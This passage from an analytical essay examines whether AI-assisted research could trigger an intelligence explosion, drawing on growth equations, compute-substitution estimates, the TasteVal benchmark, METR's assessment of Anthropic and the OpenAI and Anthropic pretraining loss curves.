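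The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If the time horizon doubled every three months, as Chan and colleagues report for research tasks, it would go from three hours to eight in a little over four months. In an earlier report from the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year later.

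## Whether AI research pays back enough to sustain its own acceleration

Sceptics such as Thorstad stress that discoveries get harder to find, while Chan and colleagues stress that AI could supply far more researchers. Both effects can be real, and whether progress accelerates depends on which is stronger. Economists compare them with a standard equation, and several recent forecasts depend on the values of its two exponents.

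### The break-even point

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a given computer, and let *R* be research effort. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-b}R^{m}$$

Here *k* is a constant, the exponent *m* reflects the benefit of extra effort, and the exponent *b* reflects how quickly improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues call these exponents *λ* and *β*. With a fixed number of human researchers and *b* = 0.7, the percentage growth rate falls by 38% each time *A* doubles.

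Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this case in 2025. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*, and the percentage growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{m-b}$$

Growth speeds up if the returns to research, *r* = *m*/*b*, exceed 1. The table assumes that *m* = 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

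| Doublings of *A* | Growth rate if *b* = 0.7 | Time taken | Growth rate if *b* = 1.4 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | – | 1× | – |
| 1 | 1.23× | 1 year | 0.76× | 1 year |
| 3 | 1.87× | 2.5 years | 0.44× | 4.1 years |
| 5 | 2.83× | 3.4 years | 0.25× | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 8× | 4.7 years | 0.06× | 47 years |

With *b* = 0.7, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 23%, and the equation reaches infinity after 5.3 years. With *b* = 1.4, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 24%. Software then keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly, even though AI does all the work and the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

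When *m* = 1, the ratio *r* equals 1/*b*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent doubles. That number is 1.43 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. In the second case, the improvements don't bring in enough new researchers to sustain the next round.

This equation describes adding more copies of a researcher without making the copies any smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls it a model of a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The paper treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

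### What the estimates say

We can estimate *r* from past growth rates. If software has been improving at a steady percentage rate while research effort grew, the effects of the two exponents must have balanced, so *r* is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. For example, if efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, *r* would be 2.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that, in small models, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or roughly five and a half doublings. On these figures, *r* would be above 1 if research effort grew less than 44-fold over the same period.

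Effort is harder to measure than efficiency, though, because it is unclear whose work to count. The efficiency figure also has problems. Patel and Han used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations per model, and they think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also argue that better designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small runs doesn't measure.

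Chan and colleagues' average exponents, 1.40 and 1.01, give an *r* of about 1.39. A modest error in either exponent could bring *r* below the break-even point. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, more cautiously describe earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues as finding that values above 1 are possible, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by context.

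According to Smith, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find in their November 2026 article "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?" that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. They are right about the direction, but their argument requires *b* to be larger than *m*, and the rising cost per unit of progress shows only that *b* is above zero.

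Naam (2026) gives the most pessimistic estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons, as Smith summarises them, include OpenAI data in which AI automates only short pieces of the research process, and the exponentially growing compute and money needed to keep up the pace. If a strength of 1 means that each improvement leads to another of equal size, Naam's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. An initial improvement and all those that followed from it would then total between 1.1 and 1.25 times the size of the first.

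This sounds incompatible with an *r* of 1.39, but the two numbers can both be right. Let *s* be the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI software gets 1% better. The break-even condition is then

$$s \times r > 1$$

The simple model sets *s* to 1 because it assumes that AI does all the research and chips don't limit it. While people still do most of the research, *s* is much smaller. If it were 0.12 today, an *r* of 1.39 would give a loop strength of 0.17, about a sixth of what the loop needs to sustain its own acceleration. Naam's argument also covers fully autonomous AI research, so it must assume that full automation would not strengthen the loop by a factor of five or more. Evidence from the current loop can't easily establish that. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

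*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the loop in a similar way, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Two METR researchers wrote the paper with seven other economists to find out whether to expect AI's capabilities to grow faster (METR, 2026). In their model, existing algorithms affect the search for new ones both directly and by producing more capable AI, which helps with the search. The second effect can weaken if people have to do some of the work, or if there is too little compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training the next model.

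### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The most disputed of these limits is compute for experiments. A clever researcher with few chips can save compute by planning experiments more carefully, but if the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It determines how much useful research effort, *F*, comes from research compute *K* and labour *L*:

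$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight *γ* reflects how important compute is. When *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute. Below 1 they are complements, like left and right shoes. This is how *F* grows if compute stays fixed and both inputs start out equally important:

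| Increase in researchers | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.9 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.9× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 7.5× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000,000× | 2.0× | 88× | 1,000× | 250,000× |

Whitfill and Wu work out what each case means for a software-only explosion. If *σ* is above 1, the familiar condition applies and *m* must exceed *b*. If *σ* is exactly 1, *m* counts only in proportion to labour's share, so (1 − *γ*)*m* must exceed *b*. Assuming Chan and colleagues' exponents describe what happens when researchers and compute grow together, growth would accelerate only if compute's share were below about 28%.

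If *σ* is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. An explosion then requires *b* to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

This last result concerns only unlimited growth. The table shows that research effort can at most double if *σ* = 0.5, but can rise up to 512-fold if *σ* = 0.9. Both values rule out a singularity, but the second would still allow a burst of progress that most people would find alarming.

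To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Compute and staff are substitutes if companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by raising their ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated a *σ* of 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

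They then changed one assumption. Larger models need larger experiments, so researchers may need a certain number of near-frontier experiments rather than a certain amount of compute. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Under this assumption, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

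Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it enormously.

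AI research could run short of human labor as well as compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which people still have to do. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, but only more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need a human. A company with a huge and growing AI workforce could therefore still have to wait for its human staff. The model leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of training or experimental compute could prevent an intelligence explosion.

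### How well AI chooses experiments

AI could loosen the compute bottleneck if it learned more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If results carry over from models a thousandth the size of the largest, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed factor helps only once, so it doesn't change whether there is an explosion, but one that rises as AI improves could.

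In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to this, which they call experimental research taste, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their eight tasks are in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and they have kept the details secret so that models can't train on them. The test separates judgement from programming skill because the AI being tested only describes each experiment. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results.

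Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the subject first. The experts had the same coding agent and budget, but planned their experiments and interpreted the results without AI help. Models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach its final score and a model matched the score in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

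Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. For experiments that have to run one after another, a multiplier of 2 helps as much as doubling the hardware's speed. If the trend held for long, AI could get more and more out of a fixed stock of chips.

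Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. The estimated chance of a singularity driven by better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this substitution as naive, and it assumes their small tasks are representative of frontier research.

There are good reasons for doubt. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. So AI is reaching the experts' level much faster than before, but its final results are not improving any faster. The tasks are also designed to give quick, clear feedback, and someone else has already chosen the problem. Most importantly for the dispute about bottlenecks, no run used more than 40 hours on one chip. An AI that is excellent at picking small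 experiments may still be unable to tell whether the winning method will work in a training run a million times larger. The pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model depends on this difficulty, which TasteVal doesn't test.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives two reasons why a strict singularity is harder to reach than the equation suggests, even if *r* is above 1 and compute is not a constraint.

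One concerns the form of the equation. Suppose that software improves at a speed *f*(*A*) when its efficiency is *A*. The time it takes to climb from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity is

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. With the economists' power laws, it is finite whenever growth is faster than exponential. But if *A* researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of *A*, then *f* is *A* log *A*. The total is then infinite, although growth is still faster than exponential. Ord admits that this case is narrow, since it would no longer hold if researchers duplicated even a little effort or if ideas became slightly harder to find.

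The more important reason is the generation time, the length of one trip round the loop. Take the case with *b* = 0.7 again, and let the company deploy its improvements only once a year:

| Year | *A* if improvements help at once | *A* if the company deploys once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 24 |
| 6 | Already infinite | 63 |

The returns to research are the same in both columns. In the last column, *A* is finite at every date but still grows faster than exponentially, because its logarithm eventually rises by about 30% with every generation. A fixed generation time therefore makes this kind of growth much more likely than it would seem from the narrow formula *A* log *A*.

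So an estimate of *r* alone isn't enough to predict when an explosion would happen. A company that improves its model through weekly post-training would be much closer to the first column than one that trains each model from scratch. The limit also does little to rule out an explosion in the looser sense, because even a very slow loop produces a 63-fold gain in six years.

### Where the disagreement lies

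Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages, with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of progress:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour raises total research effort.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

The first two stages make up *s* in the condition above, and the third is *r*. Separating the stages makes it easier to see where people disagree. Naam's point that AI can do only short pieces of research is about the first stage. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are about the second, and Garicano and Imas's finding that ideas are getting harder to find is about the third.

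Davidson was responding to METR's investigation of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large increase in useful labour. He has also raised his estimate of the third stage, but only a little, because some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making gains easier, which is a sign of higher returns. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third stage by more, because if the extra progress didn't come from more labour, each unit of effort must have achieved more than they thought.

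Davidson remains most uncertain about the second stage. Extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast, while compute grew no faster than before. This is strong evidence that extra labour helps even without matching compute, but weaker evidence about what would happen with ten or a hundred times more labour. Davidson thinks a late bottleneck was always more plausible than an early one. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case progress on a fixed stock of chips could slow however good the researchers were.

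Whether an explosion happens also depends on how much labour produced that doubling in speed. If it took four times as much labour, the pace rises as labour to the power of 0.5, which is too low for an explosion even with *b* = 0.7. If it took only 2.5 times as much, the exponent is about 0.76, which is just high enough.

Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way". He expects fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the pace didn't keep accelerating, and he doubts society could cope with that.

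To resolve this question, it would help most to measure how much faster software improves when a company adds AI researchers but no chips for experiments. A company could give three groups the same experimental compute and starting model, but give the second group 10 times as much AI labour as the first, and the third 100 times as much. To break even, a tenfold increase in labour must make progress 10<sup>*b*</sup> times as fast, which is about 5 times if *b* is 0.7 and 25 times if it is 1.4. If the first tenfold increase met this threshold and the second did not, compute would be the kind of late bottleneck that Davidson has in mind.

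The company could estimate *b* by repeating the exercise with the same effort after its software had doubled in efficiency. A 38% slowdown in progress would put *b* at about 0.7, and a 62% slowdown would put it at about 1.4. The company would have to confirm the gains in a full-sized training run, since gains that appear only in small models would make the loop look stronger than it is. Repeating these runs for every group would be very expensive, but forecasters would learn more from a comparison at even two levels of labour than from another estimate based on the years when people did nearly all the research.

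## Whether AI progress has already jumped or accelerated

No company has published an experiment that varies the amount of AI labour while keeping the number of chips fixed, so the evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development comes mostly from the record of past models. The index scores changed pace twice, first when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and again at Anthropic from late 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026. People disagree about which of these changes were jumps, which were accelerations, and what caused them.

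### Reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves predict four measures of AI ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*), which goes to infinity at the date *t*<sub>0</sub>. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked its predictions against the next six months of data. Then they added another data point to the fit and repeated the test.

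On three of the four measures, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep, so the data show both a jump and an acceleration. The hyperbola was not the best predictor, but several other curves that bend upwards did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test is a weak way to distinguish such curves, which can be almost identical after six months and very different after five years. The pair of lines also had an advantage because the researchers already knew which models were reasoning models.

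A single straight line described the WeirdML results best. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

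The scores that Epoch AI publishes for OpenAI's models give a rough idea of the size of the jump:

| Models | Dates | Gain on the index | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 to May 2024 | 9.7 points | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | 18.4 points | 20 points |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | April to December 2025 | 5.3 points | 8 points |

The 18-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 was a steep climb in three steps rather than a single leap. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1 in between, and they scored about 135 and 142. Scores then rose by roughly 8 points a year, faster than before the climb but less than half as fast as during it. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so these rates are very approximate.

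Time horizons suggest a bigger acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* puts their growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Some of this acceleration may come from measuring ability by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose ability rose steadily could seem to accelerate as they passed through the easier range. This effect can't explain rapid growth among models that already handle tasks of several hours.

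Pretraining loss helps show the source of the gains from reasoning models. The figures below are from Kaplan's December article, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item. They use Anthropic's version of the capability index, whose scores differ from Epoch AI's by up to about two points.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
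| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Pretraining can't account for the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, so the gain must come from reinforcement learning and from the extra computing power reasoning models use when they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Pretraining still helps. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher.

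Developers achieved these gains by changing how they trained and ran their models. The gains therefore don't fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, and they provide little evidence about what happens when a model is only made larger.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was so much better than the company's earlier models that it looked like another jump. Anthropic charged about five times as much for it as for its Opus models, which suggests a much bigger model. A company that spends unusually heavily on one training run gets some of its future progress early, but it can't do that every few months.

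Later models are the best evidence of whether the pace changed too. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and Mythos scored 10 points above the trend. Models released six months later would still be about 10 points above the old trend if the pace had stayed the same, but 17.5 points above it if the pace had doubled.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. But he argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

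dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a steeper slope fits the data quite well. But another chart in the same post shows that Anthropic's other large models improved by about 35 points a year on the company's index, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue, because these smaller models would soon overtake the Mythos models.

dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, a technique called distillation. One very large model could then produce two effects, a jump of its own and a temporary acceleration in the models behind it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since the newest of the smaller models have come close to the Mythos line.

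### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models.

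A small team spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying data about released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Their main public measure is the AECI, which Anthropic built by adapting the method behind Epoch AI's index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few results link the two sets of data, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

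On the AECI, Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast in the year to October 2026 as before. Mowshowitz gives a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for this estimate, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4.

That last figure matters a lot because Anthropic could have sped up partly by adopting methods its rivals already used, which is easier than discovering them. An intelligence explosion would require the world's best models to keep improving faster and faster, and on this evidence their progress has accelerated much less than that of Anthropic's own models.

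METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would be about 1.2 times as fast. The 80% is a share of the speed-up, so it is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development work.

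Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

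Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If each normally accounts for half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If chips and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much labour after allowing for uncertainty in these shares and for ideas getting harder to find, although much higher or lower figures are possible. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

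The agreement is encouraging, but informal reports are weak evidence, and the calculation also gives some reason to doubt an explosion. If nine times the labour makes software improve only three times as fast, the pace rises with the square root of labour. By the break-even condition in the previous section, progress could then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas get harder to find quite slowly (*b* below 0.5). Davidson, interpreting the assessment, is similarly undecided about whether extra labour will keep helping this much.

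Anthropic's estimates have been close to a doubling for some time. Its public risk report in August described AI's effect on its research as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

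The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial for forecasting, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that AI plausibly caused. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

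### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss is a separate measure of progress because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. Pachocki published OpenAI's record on 22 November so that companies could use loss to agree on safety standards. It covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss was flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2.

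Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026, when the yearly fall grew about sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten.

OpenAI attaches great importance to these seemingly tiny differences. According to overfeed.news, it reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

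Some of the bend may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the flat stretch might hide some real progress. The later fall would still be real but would stand out less. Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

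Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. Each company tests its models on its own code, so one can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how low they are. Techkoll, citing an update by METR, reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

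Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The report quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some with far less. This suggests that much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods, but it doesn't by itself show whether those methods improved faster than before or whether AI found them.

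### Why loss sped up when the capability indices did not

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in 2026, though one might expect the test scores of OpenAI's models to rise faster if the models suddenly became much better predictors that year. METR's index comes from its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

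On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Loss measures only the first skill, but both indices let models write at length before they answer, so better use of long reasoning can raise scores while loss hardly changes.

Suppose better reasoning added 15 points to the index in 2025 and better prediction added nothing. If reasoning then added 5 points in 2026 and prediction added 10, the index would rise by 15 points in both years. Its line would stay straight even though loss had started to fall steeply.

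This fits the contrast between GPT-4o and o3, but it requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining picked up. That would be something of a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and chips from one to the other. METR presents the idea only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual research. dprkay raises another possibility, that capability indices tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

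The lack of a break doesn't contradict METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic. That acceleration began in late 2025, and the estimate used Anthropic's private index, which includes models and benchmarks that outsiders can't see.

### Two rival explanations

Nostalgebraist suggests one explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning roughly doubled each company's pace of progress once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with that year's speed-up.

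On this account, the overall frontier can speed up when the lead passes from one company to another. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total accelerated largely because Anthropic's share grew.

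nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the whole field, and it avoids giving different causes to two similar events. Its weakness is the date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was already a reasoning model, and its score on Epoch AI's index was 7.5 points above that of the version released four months earlier. Anthropic therefore seems to have had some of the benefit long before late 2025. One can reply that it scaled up reinforcement learning only later, which is plausible, but the public record doesn't show when it did.

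Reinforcement learning also can't explain why pretraining loss fell faster in 2026. For OpenAI, the simplest explanation is that it was catching up after more than two years in which its pretraining had barely improved. Loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4 a year later. If it had kept falling at half that rate, it would have reached 0.76 around the end of 2026, which is roughly when OpenAI got there.

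This calculation uses very few data points, and it doesn't explain why the sprint happened when it did. Better AI tools might have helped, or OpenAI may simply have returned to pretraining after concentrating on reasoning. But it shows that a sevenfold acceleration can look dramatic mainly because the earlier pace was so slow. Anthropic never had such a pause, and its loss curve shows a weaker break, which supports this reading.

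These explanations could all be true. OpenAI could have been catching up in pretraining while Anthropic gained from reinforcement learning, and AI could have sped up both.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, and OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year. The explanations imply different future rates.

| Explanation | Anthropic's index in 2027 | OpenAI's loss in 2027 |
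|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research more and more | Rises by clearly more than 29 points | Falls by clearly more than 0.156 |
| Each company sped up once, through reinforcement learning | Rises by 29 points or fewer | No prediction |
| OpenAI was catching up in pretraining | No prediction | Falls by much less than 0.156 |

The first row would be the start of an intelligence explosion, which some observers expect. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. OpenAI thinks there could be a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent series in mathematics.

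*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown instead, in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Without new chips, they can increase it fiftyfold by raising its share from 1% to 50%, but after that they can at most double it. dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again. Spending on coding agents per researcher also can't keep doubling for long unless the agents get cheaper.

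A steady 29 points in 2027 would fit either a single speed-up from reinforcement learning or AI assistance that helps a great deal but not more each year. Telling these apart would require knowing what AI contributed inside the companies, which is mostly what Anthropic redacted.

Companies might also slow down on purpose. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss. If companies do slow down, slower progress in 2027 would not show that the gains of 2026 were a one-off.
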